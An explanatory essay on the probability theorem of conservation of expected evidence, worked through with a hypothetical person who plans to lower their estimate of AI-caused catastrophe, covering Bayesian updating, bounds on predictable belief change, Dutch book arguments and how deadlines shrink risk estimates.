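# Conservation of expected evidence and the plan to lower one's estimate of AI catastrophe

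## Estimates of AI catastrophe and the plan to lower one

Conservation of expected evidence is a result in probability theory. Before a coherent reasoner sees new evidence, their confidence in a belief equals the average of the confidence levels they might have afterwards, with each level weighted by how likely it now seems. The evidence may strengthen or weaken the belief a great deal, but a coherent reasoner can't expect it, on average, to move them in a direction they picked beforehand.

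Many people now estimate the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity, often called p(doom). Some find their estimate hard to live with and want a lower one. But by conservation of expected evidence, anyone who already expects to find good grounds for a lower estimate should, it seems, hold the lower estimate today. Whether that objection succeeds depends on how the estimate is supposed to fall, which could happen in quite a few ways.

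A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition, given as a probability from 0 to 1. Someone who has just rolled a fair die under a cup has a credence of 1/6, about 17%, that it shows a six. The die has already landed, so the number reflects the roller's information about it.

Now a friend peeks under the cup and truthfully reports an even number. Three faces remain possible, so the credence in a six should rise to 1/3. This is called *conditioning*. A person who learns evidence E replaces their credence in a hypothesis H with the credence they previously had in H given E, written P(H|E). This equals P(H and E) divided by P(E), or here 1/6 divided by 1/2. The roller could have calculated the 1/3 before the friend looked.

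An *expected value* is the average of the possible values, each weighted by its probability. For one roll of a die it is 3.5, which is not on any face, so "expected" here doesn't mean "what will probably happen". Credences also have expected values. Before the friend peeks, the roller knows that the report is equally likely to be "even" or "odd", and that the roller's credence in a six will rise to 1/3 if it is "even" and fall to 0 if it is "odd". The average of 1/3 and 0 is 1/6, the roller's original credence.

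### Which catastrophe, and by when

People often give a P(doom) without defining the outcome it refers to. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collected several of the best-known estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, a figure that Axios gives without a date. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", without specifying an event or a date. Ranking the three men's level of worry by these figures would mean very little, because the figures don't share a defined outcome and period. Axios also points out that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology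 without precedent.

Surveys at least give every respondent the same wording. One widely cited question, from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, asked how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. It set no deadline, so the answers are not estimates for any particular period. The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that their answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and their answers clustered much more tightly, around a median of 10.0%.

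Small changes of wording may also matter. The *Public Event* study asked the audience at a Harvard event an adapted version of the question, with a parenthesis about "unimpeded" development. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The study lists the changed wording as one possible reason for the gap, along with a self-selected audience, a different answer format and more than two years of AI progress, so the comparison can't show how much the wording contributed. Some of the disagreement between people is surely real. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. It's hard to believe that a definition could close that gap.

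An estimate of the chance of catastrophe depends heavily on the period it covers. If the risk were a steady 1% a year, the chance would be a little under 10% over ten years and about 22% over twenty-five. Somebody who says 20% in June, thinking of the next quarter-century, and 10% in August, thinking of the next decade, may not have changed their mind. Shortening the period is the easiest way to get a smaller number, but it is worthless because the yearly risk stays the same.

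### The planner

Suppose a person, the planner, is considering a fixed question: will AI cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, by the end of 2050? In early June, the planner's credence is 20%. They sleep badly and read the news at two in the morning, and they resolve to lower their credence to 10% by the end of the summer. They haven't yet worked out what this would involve. A *planned comforting revision* is a lower estimate that someone intends to reach because it would make them feel better.

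Expecting an AI catastrophe does distress people. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the crushing weight of expecting everyone one values to be destroyed within a decade or two. In September 2026, a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI labs of gambling with people's lives, drew over 110 million views and set off what Axios called an online panic. In CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026), two therapists who treat anxiety said more of their clients were anxious about AI, though the students in the same report worried about privacy and overreliance on AI rather than extinction. The psychiatrist Jo (2026), in *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, counts existential and catastrophic fear as one of five kinds of AI anxiety. Jo describes using cognitive behavioural therapy in a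 way that comes close to telling patients to revise their estimates. The therapist helps them examine the evidence for a frightening thought and addresses, among other habits, their "overestimation of probability". Jo's examples concern losing a job, and Jo concedes that there are few studies of treatment. Extinction is also harder to treat this way because a therapist needs some idea of the right estimate to call a patient's too high, and researchers' estimates range from 0% to 100%.

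Much of the other advice does not involve changing one's estimate. The CBS therapists suggest taking in less AI content and attending to what one can control. *You will be OK*, a LessWrong post by a researcher who works on making AI safe, declines to debate p(doom) and argues that if there is some probability X of a doom beyond a person's control, that person does better to live in the remaining 1−X. A reader could follow this advice fully and still hold an estimate of 20%. Another LessWrong post, *Consider chilling out in 2028*, written around mid-2025, comes closer to scheduling a revision. It asks readers to stop and reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels basically as it did at the time of writing, and its author already leans towards thinking that things are less dire than they seem. However, the post schedules only a review and gives no figure that readers should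 reach.

The planner is hypothetical, but Smith (2026) describes a similar, messier real case in *(Somewhat) More Optimistic*. Work on a book about AI and human extinction had left him depressed by December 2025, and before Christmas he vowed to lighten up for the sake of his friends and family. His behaviour mostly improved, but his pessimism didn't change. About a month before he wrote the piece, he began to feel more hopeful, and it bothered him that he could point to no specific cause. He read further into the sceptics of rapid AI progress only afterwards, and found arguments to support the feeling. He wonders whether he sees grounds for hope or chooses to find them. Smith set himself no target and gives no personal estimate from before or after (he does cite a risk analyst's calculation of 12.8% for extinction by 2070), so his case can't show whether a planned revision works. It does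 show how hard it can be, even for the person involved, to tell whether an argument caused a change of mind or was found afterwards.

### What the resolution could mean

The resolution "I will be at 10% by the end of the summer" is ambiguous, and whether it is reasonable depends on what the planner means.

The planner may mean to look at more evidence. Suppose they formed their 20% estimate from headlines and intend to spend the summer reading properly, hoping to end up near 10%. Probability theory doesn't rule this out, but they must be willing to end up at 30% if the reading leads there. If 20% was a sound summary of what they knew in June, the estimates they might reach, weighted by their probabilities, must average 20%.

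Or the planner may mean to correct an error. Perhaps they took the 20% from a podcast guest who was answering a different question, or counted one argument three times because three people had repeated it. In that case they are correcting how they handled evidence they already have, not forecasting what new evidence will show. Such a correction can justify a lower number, even a much lower one, but a deadline in August would be odd, because someone who knows about a mistake and its size can fix it right away.

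The planner may instead intend to lower the belief by any means that works. They might read only the reassuring writers, mute everyone else, repeat a soothing sentence at bedtime, or take a pill if one existed. The goal is then the lower belief itself, and evidence is at most one way to reach it. This plan invites the objection most directly, but the method still matters. Conservation of expected evidence applies when a person learns something and conditions on it. Taking a pill teaches the planner nothing about AI, so an objection to the pill has to rest on some other principle.

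People don't always know which of these they are doing, and the planner may drift from one to another between June and August. One test is to ask what they would do if a careful book they were reading in mid-July made 30% look right. A planner who is investigating the question would move to 30%. One who is correcting an error would make the correction and then raise the corrected figure because of the book. One who wants to reach 10% by whatever works would stop reading the book.

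### Where the idea comes from

Conservation of expected evidence is a special case of the *law of total expectation*, a textbook result much older than the worry about AI. The law states that the average of a set of group averages, each weighted by the size of its group, equals the average of the whole. For example, the mean height in a school equals the average of the mean heights of its classes, weighted by the number of pupils in each. In conservation of expected evidence, possible pieces of evidence replace the classes, and credences replace the heights. Probabilists call a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value a *martingale*, so the result is also called the martingale property.

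In 1984, Bas van Fraassen's "Belief and the Will" proposed the Reflection principle, which is closely related to the theorem of conservation of expected evidence. It requires a person's present credence to match the credence they expect their future self to hold. Unlike the theorem, it also applies to changes in credence that don't come from evidence.

The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later named the principle in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). He starts from Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 wrote down how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took a bad life as proof of guilt, but also a good one, since witches supposedly took care to seem virtuous. They likewise treated both fear and calm in prison as signs of guilt. Yudkowsky argues that this was incoherent as well as unfair, because if a wicked life is evidence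 of witchcraft, a virtuous life has to be evidence against it. He concludes that a person can seek evidence to test a theory but never to confirm it, because no honest plan of inquiry will raise their confidence on average. The same reasoning applies to lowering confidence, so someone who plans to lower their estimate of AI catastrophe can't expect honest inquiry to lower it on average.

In May 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the principle to AI risk in an essay on predictable updating. He wrote mostly for people with low estimates, who could see that AI would become far more capable and who would probably be frightened when it did. He argued that if they could foresee this fear and thought it would be warranted, they should already be more worried. He counted himself among them, having put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% in 2021 and more than doubled the figure soon afterwards.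 The same arithmetic applies to someone who expects their estimate to fall. But hardly anyone sets out to become more frightened, while someone who plans to lower their estimate has a reason to want the lower number that is unrelated to its accuracy.

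## Why a coherent reasoner cannot expect to end up lower on average

### The proof for two outcomes

Suppose an independent panel is testing whether current methods can keep highly capable AI systems under control, and will announce its verdict in August. Let E be the announcement that the methods work. Let H be the catastrophe that worries the planner, with its deadline of the end of 2050. If H comes true, it will do so either in a world where the panel announced success or in one where it didn't. So

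P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

By the definition of P(H|E), P(H and E) equals P(H|E) times P(E). The same goes for not-E. Substituting both products gives

P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not-E)P(not-E)

The left-hand side is the planner's credence in June. If the planner conditions on the verdict, their credence in August will be P(H|E) after an announcement of success and P(H|not-E) otherwise. The right-hand side multiplies each of these by its probability and adds the results, which gives the expected value of the August credence. The June credence therefore equals that expected value.

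Counting futures makes the equation easier to see. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures and 200 contain the catastrophe, so the planner's estimate is 20%. The panel announces success in 750 futures, 75 of which end in catastrophe. The other 250 futures contain the remaining 125 catastrophes. The planner's estimate would therefore fall to 10% if the panel announced success and rise to 50% if it didn't. The planner learns from the verdict which group their future is in, but sorting the futures into groups doesn't change the total number of catastrophes, so the average of the two estimates, weighted by the size of each group, is still 20%.

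In a comment under *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a reader rearranged the equation to show that changes in credence must average zero, weighted by their probability. The planner's credence has a 75% chance of falling by 10 percentage points and a 25% chance of rising by 30. The expected fall and the expected rise are each 7.5 points, so they cancel.

### More outcomes and more news

A verdict could easily come in more than two kinds. If the possible outcomes are E1, E2 and so on up to En, the same steps give

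P(H) = P(H|E1)P(E1) + P(H|E2)P(E2) + ... + P(H|En)P(En)

Suppose the planner gives a 30% chance to a complete success, which would move their estimate to 5%, and a 40% chance to a partial success, which would move it to 15%. They give a 20% chance to a failure that would move it to 35%, and a 10% chance to an alarming failure that would move it to 55%. Multiplying each estimate by its probability gives 1.5, 6, 7 and 5.5 points, which add up to 20.

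Reading the evidence gradually does not change this result. After the planner has read one article, the equation applies again to the next, with the new credence on the left. Averaging over all the steps gives the original credence, so a coherent planner who starts at 20% and reads something every day from June to August still has an expected final credence of 20%.

The planner can, however, choose how far their credence might move. A dull book might leave them at 19% or 21%, while the panel's verdict could leave them at 10% or 50%. An infallible oracle would take them to 0% or 100%. Since the planner is at 20%, they should think there is an 80% chance that the oracle would announce no catastrophe, so somebody frightened by a 20% estimate should think the full truth would probably be a relief. The average stays at 20% because there is also a 20% chance that the oracle would announce a catastrophe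 and raise their credence to 100%.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proposition H has to stay fixed. If the planner's June estimate is for catastrophe by 2050 and their August estimate is for catastrophe by 2040, the equation doesn't relate the two.

The outcomes must exclude each other and cover every case, including silence, which people usually leave out. The panel might miss its deadline or lose its funding and publish nothing. The planner might give a 60% chance to a published success that lowers their estimate to 10%, a 20% chance to a published failure that raises it to 50%, and a 20% chance to silence that leaves it at 20%. The weighted average is 20%, which matches their current estimate, as it should. But if panels tend to withhold embarrassing results, silence is itself mildly bad news, and the planner's estimate should rise gradually as August passes without a report.

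The planner also has to respond to the news by conditioning. Suppose they would overreact to good news, falling to 5% when 10% was right, and underreact to bad news, rising only to 30% when 50% was right. With a 75% chance of good news and a 25% chance of bad news, their expected credence is 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 30%, or about 11%. This is almost exactly as low as they wanted, but the drop comes entirely from misreading the verdict in both cases.

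The proof also assumes that the planner forgets nothing, since it compares a person with a later self who knows everything the earlier one knew and something more. A person who is certain today of what they had for lunch can expect to be much less certain in a year, even if they learn nothing new about it.

All the probabilities in the equation must also belong to the same person. *When Several Bayesians Agree that There will be no Reasoning* considers an onlooker who accepts an investigator's statistical model but starts from a different prior, or credence before the evidence arrives. Suppose the planner has a friend who puts the catastrophe at 5%. They agree about how often the panel would announce success in worlds that are heading for catastrophe (37.5% of the time) and in worlds that aren't (about 84%). Because the friend thinks catastrophe is less likely than the planner does, the friend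 gives good news an 82% chance, while the planner gives it 75%. The friend therefore expects the planner's credence in August to average about 17%. A friend who puts the catastrophe at 50% would expect it to average about 26%.

So another person can coherently predict that the planner's estimate will fall on average. An optimistic friend may reasonably tell them, "You'll feel better about this by September." But the planner can't adopt that forecast without also adopting some of the friend's optimism about AI, and if they have good reason to do that, they can do it in June.

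### Direction and average

A coherent reasoner can sometimes predict the direction in which they will probably change their mind, but the average change they expect must be zero. Someone about to lift the cup off the die has a credence of 1/6 in a six, and is 5/6 sure that this credence will fall to zero. The probable fall from 17% to 0% is balanced by the less probable but larger rise from 17% to 100%. People sometimes shorten the principle to "you can never predict the direction in which you will change your mind", which is wrong because it leaves out "on average". *Conservation of Expected Evidence* includes this qualification, and explains that a high chance of weak evidence on one side must balance a low chance of strong evidence on the other.

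The shortened version is true when the possible rises and falls are equally large, because then they must also be equally likely. Someone at 50% who will end the day at either 40% or 60% must consider the two equally likely. But the planner waiting for the panel can be 75% sure that their credence will fall to 10%, provided they see a 25% chance that it will rise to 50%.

Someone who believed the shortened version might conclude in June that they should already be at 10%, because they will probably be there in August. That would be a mistake, because the panel hasn't reported yet and there is a one in four chance that its verdict will be bad enough to justify 50%.

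Part of the trouble is the word "expect". A planner whose credence is 20% in June and who says they expect to be at 10% by September may only mean that 10% is the most likely result, which can be coherent. Whether it is depends on the other possible results and their probabilities. Suppose the planner gives a 70% chance of reaching 10%, a 20% chance of staying at 20% and a 10% chance of rising to 30%. The weighted average is 7 plus 4 plus 3, or 14%, so the forecast doesn't fit the present credence of 20%.

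The sum shows that the planner's numbers are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. Perhaps today's estimate should be 14%. Perhaps the chance of reaching 10% is much lower than 70%. Or perhaps bad news would raise the estimate far more than the planner likes to imagine, in which case the forecast is consistent if the remaining 10% of cases end at 90% (7 plus 4 plus 9 is 20). A planner who wants a lower number will naturally prefer the first explanation, because it is the only one that lowers today's estimate. It may be right, but they need a better reason for choosing it than that preference.

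### How likely a fall to 10% can be

The same arithmetic sets a ceiling on how confident the planner can be of reaching any target. Let p be the present credence, l the lower target and u the highest value that the credence could reach by the end of the summer. Let q be the chance of ending at or below l. In those cases the final credence is at most l, and in all the others it is at most u. The average of all the cases has to be p, so

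p ≤ ql + (1 − q)u

and rearranging gives

q ≤ (u − p)/(u − l)

The planner's p is 20% and l is 10%. If the worst possible news would make them certain of catastrophe, u is 100%, and the ceiling on their confidence of reaching 10% is 80/90, or 89%. If that news would raise their estimate only to 50%, the ceiling is 30/40, or 75%, and if it would raise it only to 30%, the ceiling is 10/20, or 50%. Targets closer to 20% have higher ceilings, as the table shows.

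| Highest estimate the planner could reach | Ceiling on the chance of ending at 15% or below | Ceiling for 10% or below | Ceiling for 5% or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 94% | 89% | 84% |
| 50% | 86% | 75% | 67% |
| 30% | 67% | 50% | 40% |

The planner might hope to improve these odds by reading more books. Suppose the first book is equally likely to move their estimate to 10% or 30%. If it moves to 10%, they stop reading. If it moves to 30%, they read a second book, which is equally likely to move it to 10% or 50%. If it moves to 50%, they read a third, which is equally likely to move it to 10% or 90%. Their chance of having reached 10% is 50% after one book, 75% after two and 87.5% after three.

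This is like a gambler doubling the stake after every loss, and it has the same weakness. The planner usually gets the small reduction they wanted, but one time in eight all three books disappoint them and they finish the summer at 90%. A fourth book that would move them from 90% to either 10% or 100% has only a one-in-nine chance of moving them to 10%. That brings the total chance of success to 89%, the ceiling in the table, and no other rule for when to stop can raise it. *When Several Bayesians Agree that There will be no Reasoning* examines whether an investigator could go further and design a series of experiments that was certain to lower the probability of a hypothesis, and sets out conditions under which this is impossible.

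The computer scientist Davis (2013), in *Bounding changes in probability over time*, proved the 89% ceiling by a slightly different route, using the planner's credence that there will be no catastrophe. When the catastrophe estimate falls from 20% to 10%, that credence rises from 80% to 90%. Among the futures where news takes the planner to 90%, at least nine in ten must be free of catastrophe. If such news had more than an 80/90 chance of arriving, more than 80% of all futures would have to be free of catastrophe, which contradicts the planner's starting credence of 80%. Davis's ceiling also covers the chance of *ever* reaching 10%, even briefly, and it doesn't require the pieces of evidence to be independent. He also constructed processes that reach the ceiling, which shows that it can't be lowered in general.

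Davis proved in the same way that the chance of a credence ever rising from p to a higher value is at most p divided by that value. The planner therefore has at most a 50% chance of ever going from 20% to 40%, and at most a 20% chance of ever becoming certain of catastrophe. In general, the chance that a credence will ever multiply by x is at most 1/x, however small it is to begin with. For example, someone at 1% has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%.

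The 50% limit on a credence's chance of doubling doesn't apply to halving. The planner's chance of halving their 20% can be as high as 89%, and someone at 2% could be up to 99% sure of one day being at 1%. A small credence can rise much further than it can fall, so an unlikely large rise can balance a very likely small fall. Someone nearly certain of catastrophe has little room to rise, so a large fall must be unlikely. At 99%, the chance of ever coming down to 50% is at most 2%.

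Repeated changes of mind are even less likely, because the ceilings on their probabilities multiply. A planner who gives themselves an 89% chance of reaching 10% by the end of August can have at most a 50% chance of going back up to 20% after that. In June, they can therefore be at most 44% sure of both falling to 10% and returning to 20%. A planner who fully expects to calm down over the summer and then be just as frightened again by Christmas can't have reached both expectations through honest conditioning.

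The 89% figure is probably too high for the planner. To use it, they would have to believe they had an 11% chance of becoming completely certain of catastrophe by the end of August, and it's hard to imagine what they could read in three months that would justify certainty about the year 2050. A ceiling of 50% on their estimate, or perhaps even 30%, seems more realistic. The lower the ceiling, the less confident they can be that the summer's reading will reassure them.

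### The objection to the plan

These results make it possible to state the objection to the planner's resolution as an argument. "Expects" here refers to the average.

1. In June the planner is at 20% and expects to be at 10% by the end of August.
2. The fall will come from reasons the planner already has, from reasons they don't have yet, or from something other than reasons.
3. If they already have good reasons for 10%, those reasons support 10% today, and the planner should move today.
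4. If they don't have the reasons yet, a planner who will condition on whatever turns up must expect an average of 20%, and has no ground for expecting 10%.
5. If the fall will come from something other than reasons, it isn't learning, and gives the planner no ground for thinking 10% more accurate than 20%.
6. So the planner should either move today or give up the idea that they can expect honest inquiry to bring them down to 10%.

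A planner can resolve to lower their estimate without forecasting that they will, just as people resolve to run a marathon while giving themselves a 30% chance of finishing. Hoping that the evidence turns out well isn't a mistake, as long as the planner's confidence stays within the ceilings. A planner who is 95% sure of reaching 10% has exceeded them. Even if they became certain of catastrophe in the remaining 5% of cases, their average estimate would be 14.5% (0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 100%).

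People may also need time to work out what follows from reasons they already have. A student who knows the rules of arithmetic will still want a few minutes and a pencil to multiply two six-digit numbers. The planner may likewise have read an argument without thinking it through. But until they think it through, they don't know what they will conclude, so they are in much the same position as someone with an unread book. They shouldn't expect this thinking to lower their estimate unless something they already know points that way, such as a mistake they've spotted in their original estimate.

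Some philosophers reject the step about reasons the planner doesn't have yet. They argue that a rational person can sometimes expect their credence to shift in a particular direction, especially when it isn't clear how they ought to respond to the evidence. The algebra can't settle that dispute, because it assumes the person will condition on evidence they can identify.

If a holiday or a pill lowers the planner's estimate without giving them a reason to change it, the new number is no better supported than the old one. The planner may still have good reasons to want a holiday. The only mistake would be to count the lower number as something they found out.

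A real plan will often combine correcting a past mistake with hoping that new evidence will lower the estimate. Suppose the planner realises in June that they counted one argument twice, and that removing the duplicate lowers their credence from 20% to 15%. They also hope that reading over the summer will lower it by another 5 points. They should move to 15% immediately, and then expect their credence after the summer's reading to be 15% on average.

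### Betting on the planner's change of mind

A planner whose numbers don't add up has broken a rule of probability theory. To explain why that matters, philosophers have often used a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that a person considers fair one by one, but which together are certain to lose them money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned only in passing that someone who violates the probability axioms is open to such a scheme, and philosophers have debated ever since what he meant to show by it. Others later extended the idea from the beliefs a person holds at one time to how those beliefs should change.

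Suppose a bookmaker sells a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens. In June the planner's credence is 20%, so they consider $20 a fair price and buy the ticket. By the end of August their credence has fallen to 10% as planned, so they consider $10 a fair price and sell the ticket back to the bookmaker for that amount. They have lost $10 whether or not the catastrophe ever happens. A bookmaker who knows about the plan can make this profit without knowing anything about AI.

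This version depends on the planner being certain to reach 10%. If they aren't certain, the bookmaker has to add side bets to the ticket, on what the planner's own estimate will be at the end of August. Take the planner who gave themselves a 70% chance of ending at 10%, a 20% chance of 20% and a 10% chance of 30%. The side bets pay this planner $4 if the estimate is 10%, and cost them $6 if it is 20% or $16 if it is 30%. The side bets are fair by the planner's own probabilities, since 70% of $4 is $2.80, which equals 20% of $6 plus 10% of $16.

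| Estimate at the end of August | Result on the ticket | Result on the side bets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$10 | +$4 | −$6 |
| 20% | $0 | −$6 | −$6 |
| 30% | +$10 | −$16 | −$6 |

The planner loses $6 every time, which matches the 6-point gap between their current estimate of 20% and the 14% they expect on average. The bookmaker can't guarantee a loss for the planner who is waiting for the panel. That planner would lose $10 on the ticket 75% of the time and gain $30 the other 25%. These outcomes average to zero, and fair side bets can't turn an average of zero into a certain loss.

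A certain loss may not prove that someone is irrational. Christensen (1991), in *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs*, examined the betting arguments for conditioning and for the Reflection principle, and pointed out that a bookmaker can exploit two different people in the same way. Suppose the planner is at 20% and their sister is at 10% at the same time. The bookmaker sells the planner a $100 ticket on catastrophe for $20 and buys an identical ticket from the sister for $10. The tickets cancel out, and the family has lost $10 whatever happens. Neither of them need be irrational, because people with different information or judgement often disagree. If a certain loss doesn't show that anything is wrong with the planner and their sister, it's not obvious why it should show that something is wrong with the planner's estimates in June and August.

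A defender of the betting argument can answer that the two cases aren't quite alike. The planner and their sister have separate bank accounts and formed their opinions separately, whereas the planner in June is deliberately arranging to disagree with themselves in August. That does seem like an important difference, but it means the fault is in the arranging, and the bets only express that fault in money. A planner who sees the scheme coming can also refuse to buy the ticket in June, since they already know what they will sell it for.

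Christensen's reply weakens the betting argument a good deal but does not affect the theorem, because the proof doesn't involve bets. Someone persuaded by the reply could think it rational to have a later self who disagrees with them, but still couldn't claim to expect that disagreement to come from conditioning on evidence.

The price of a ticket that pays out on catastrophe also doesn't measure anyone's credence. If humanity is extinct, nobody can pay out or spend the winnings, so a sensible buyer would offer almost nothing for the ticket, however likely they thought the catastrophe was.

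A ticket that pays $100 if there is no catastrophe by the end of 2050 avoids part of this problem, because it pays out in a world where people can collect. Leaving interest aside, the planner values it at $80 in June and $90 at the end of August, so if they sell one in June and buy it back in August, they lose the same $10. Discounting the payout at 3% interest over about 25 years reduces the loss to roughly $5. A buyer would still have to trust that someone will honour the ticket in 2051.

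### Judging a fall after it has happened

If the planner is at 10% in September, that does not prove they fooled themselves. Conservation of expected evidence limits what the planner could expect in June, but an honest inquiry could still end at a lower estimate. With the panel's verdict, it had a 75% chance of ending at 10%.

A fall in the planner's estimate doesn't show whether it has moved closer to the truth. *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* gives the example of Alice, who has a credence of 10% that a die is loaded. A loaded die would show a five 20% of the time, and a fair die one time in six. If she throws a five, her credence that the die is loaded should rise to 2/17, about 11.8%. If she throws anything else, it should fall to 8/83, about 9.6%. If the die really is loaded, there is still an 80% chance that it will show something other than a five, so Alice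 will probably become less confident of the truth even though she reasons correctly. Averaged over the possible throws of the loaded die, her credence rises very slightly, to just over 10.06%.

The fall in the planner's estimate may still be some evidence of bias. Suppose the friend initially thought the planner was equally likely to inquire honestly, with a 75% chance of reaching 10%, or to make sure of reaching 10% by any means available. On learning that the planner is at 10%, the friend should raise their credence in the second possibility from 50% to 57%. The change is small because an honest planner would usually have reached 10% too. The friend would learn more by asking what the panel announced or by looking at a long series of the planner's estimates.

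## When a falling estimate can be predicted without error

In several common situations, a coherent person should say "my estimate will probably be lower in ten years". The probable fall is balanced by a less likely but larger rise, which is easy to overlook when it would happen only in futures where nobody is left to report it.

### Expecting the evidence to agree

Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely should usually expect new evidence to reassure them, because evidence tends to point towards the truth. Suppose the planner puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and a test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not a catastrophe is coming. Out of 100 futures, 80 are safe, and the test is reassuring in 64 of them. It is also wrongly reassuring in 4 of the 20 that end in catastrophe. The planner therefore has a 68% chance of good news, which would lower their estimate to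 4/68, or about 6%, and a 32% chance of bad news, which would raise it to 50%.

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% would see a 77% chance of good news from the same test, while someone at 80% would see only a 32% chance. People who are nearly sure of catastrophe should usually expect bad news, which would raise their estimate further.

Carlsmith used this to check his own estimate. His 2021 estimate of 5% seemed to imply that he would probably become less worried as evidence came in, but he later doubted that he would have predicted this if asked. The planner can do the same check. If their estimate is 20% but they expect each new model to leave them much more frightened than the last, 20% is probably too low.

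Reassurance often comes from something not happening. Carlsmith imagines a scientist who doesn't believe in God but would change her mind if God appeared in a tower of flames. Every moment without flames should make her a very slightly more confident atheist. Carlsmith also recalls overhearing someone say in 2018 that he would accept empirical arguments for worrying about AI, but only a priori arguments for comfort. This repeats the mistake of the witches' accusers, because under that rule no experiment could count against the fear.

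### Years without a catastrophe

When a question has a deadline, the estimate can fall just because time passes. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% risk of catastrophe in each of the 24 years from 2027 to 2050, provided that none has happened already. The chance of getting through all 24 years is 0.99^24, or 78.6%, so at the start of 2027 their estimate is 21.4%. If ten years pass safely, only 14 remain and the estimate is 13.1%. They can calculate this fall in advance and be 90.4% sure of it, since that is the chance of ten safe years.

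In the other 9.6% of futures, the catastrophe has happened by the start of 2037, and anyone who knew about it would put its probability at 100%. The average estimate is 0.904 × 13.1% + 0.096 × 100%, which is again 21.4%. The average is the same for every other date.

| Start of | Chance of no catastrophe so far | Estimate if there has been none | Average over all futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 100% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
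| 2032 | 95.1% | 17.4% | 21.4% |
| 2037 | 90.4% | 13.1% | 21.4% |
| 2042 | 86.0% | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| 2047 | 81.8% | 3.9% | 21.4% |
| 2051 | 78.6% | 0% | 21.4% |

In 2037, this person still puts the yearly risk at 1%. Their estimate has fallen because fewer years are left before the deadline, not because they discovered that AI is safer than they thought.

The passage of time alone would barely lower the planner's estimate by August. If their 20% comes from a constant risk between June 2026 and the end of 2050, that risk is about 0.9% a year, and a summer without a catastrophe lowers the estimate to 19.8%. If there is still no catastrophe, the estimate would reach 10% in 2039. The planner can be 89% sure that it will, the highest confidence possible under Davis's proof, because only the catastrophe itself could prevent it.

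The risk in the coming year can grow even while the total risk shrinks. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, discuss a party in a Graham Greene novel, where the host offers six guests a barrel of six Christmas crackers. He tells them that five contain cheques for 2 million Swiss francs and the sixth contains a bomb, though the bomb may be a hoax. Suppose the guests think there is a 50% chance that the bomb is real. Each cracker they pull safely lowers that chance, which falls to 1/7 after five. But each safe pull also raises the chance that the next cracker will explode, from 1/12 for the first cracker to 1/7 for the last, where a real bomb would then have to be.

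The same thing happens, much more weakly, to someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 20% and thinks it equally likely to come in any of the 24 years. If none has occurred by the start of the last year, their estimate of the risk for the coming year will have risen from 0.8% to 1.0%, while their estimate for all the remaining time to 2050 will have fallen from 20% to 1%.

People find this reasoning hard. Falk and colleagues asked 61 students about a letter with an 80% chance of being somewhere in an eight-drawer desk, and about a late bus with a 60% chance of still running. Each student judged the total chance in one story and the chance at the next step in the other. Only 12 got both directions right, and nobody who had to give numbers got all of them right. Many kept the total chance fixed however many drawers were empty. One of them wrote, "The probability that the letter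 is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" The correct answer is 67% after four empty drawers and 33% after seven, which can be found by picturing ten equally likely places, eight in the desk and two elsewhere, and crossing off each empty drawer. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 20%, and still puts it at 20% in 2045, has made the students' mistake, unless they have found reasons to think the remaining years are more dangerous.

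A person can sometimes be certain that their credence will shift in one direction as time passes. *To Thine Own Self Be Untrue* (2008) examines a paradox from the philosopher Alan Hájek. An installer will arrive at some unknown time after 8 a.m. and before 4 p.m., and the customer thinks that morning and afternoon are equally likely. As soon as any time passes without a visit, afternoon becomes more likely, so the customer knows in advance that there will be a moment when they favour the afternoon. That is no reason to favour it the night before. The installer might come one second after eight, and then the moment would be very short and the shift tiny. For any fixed time, the customer's expected credence in the afternoon is still 50%. By 10 a.m., there is a 25% chance that the installer has already been, and a 75% chance that the customer is still waiting with a credence of 2/3 in the afternoon.

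So far, the yearly risk has been a known number. Someone who is unsure of it can also learn about it from safe years, but usually not much. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* considers two theories about Western arms for Ukraine. In one, each new type of weapon brings a 2% chance that Russia uses a tactical nuclear weapon, and in the other the chance is zero. Someone who starts with even odds and sees three new types arrive without a nuclear response should lower the probability of the first theory only to 48.5%.

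The same calculation works for AI. Suppose a person thinks a yearly risk of 2% and a yearly risk of zero are equally likely, so they estimate a 19.2% chance of catastrophe over the 24 years. After ten safe years, their credence in the 2% risk should fall to 45%, and their estimate for the remaining 14 years should be 11.1%. If they had learned nothing about which theory was right, their estimate would still have fallen to 12.3%, so most of the drop comes from having fewer years left.

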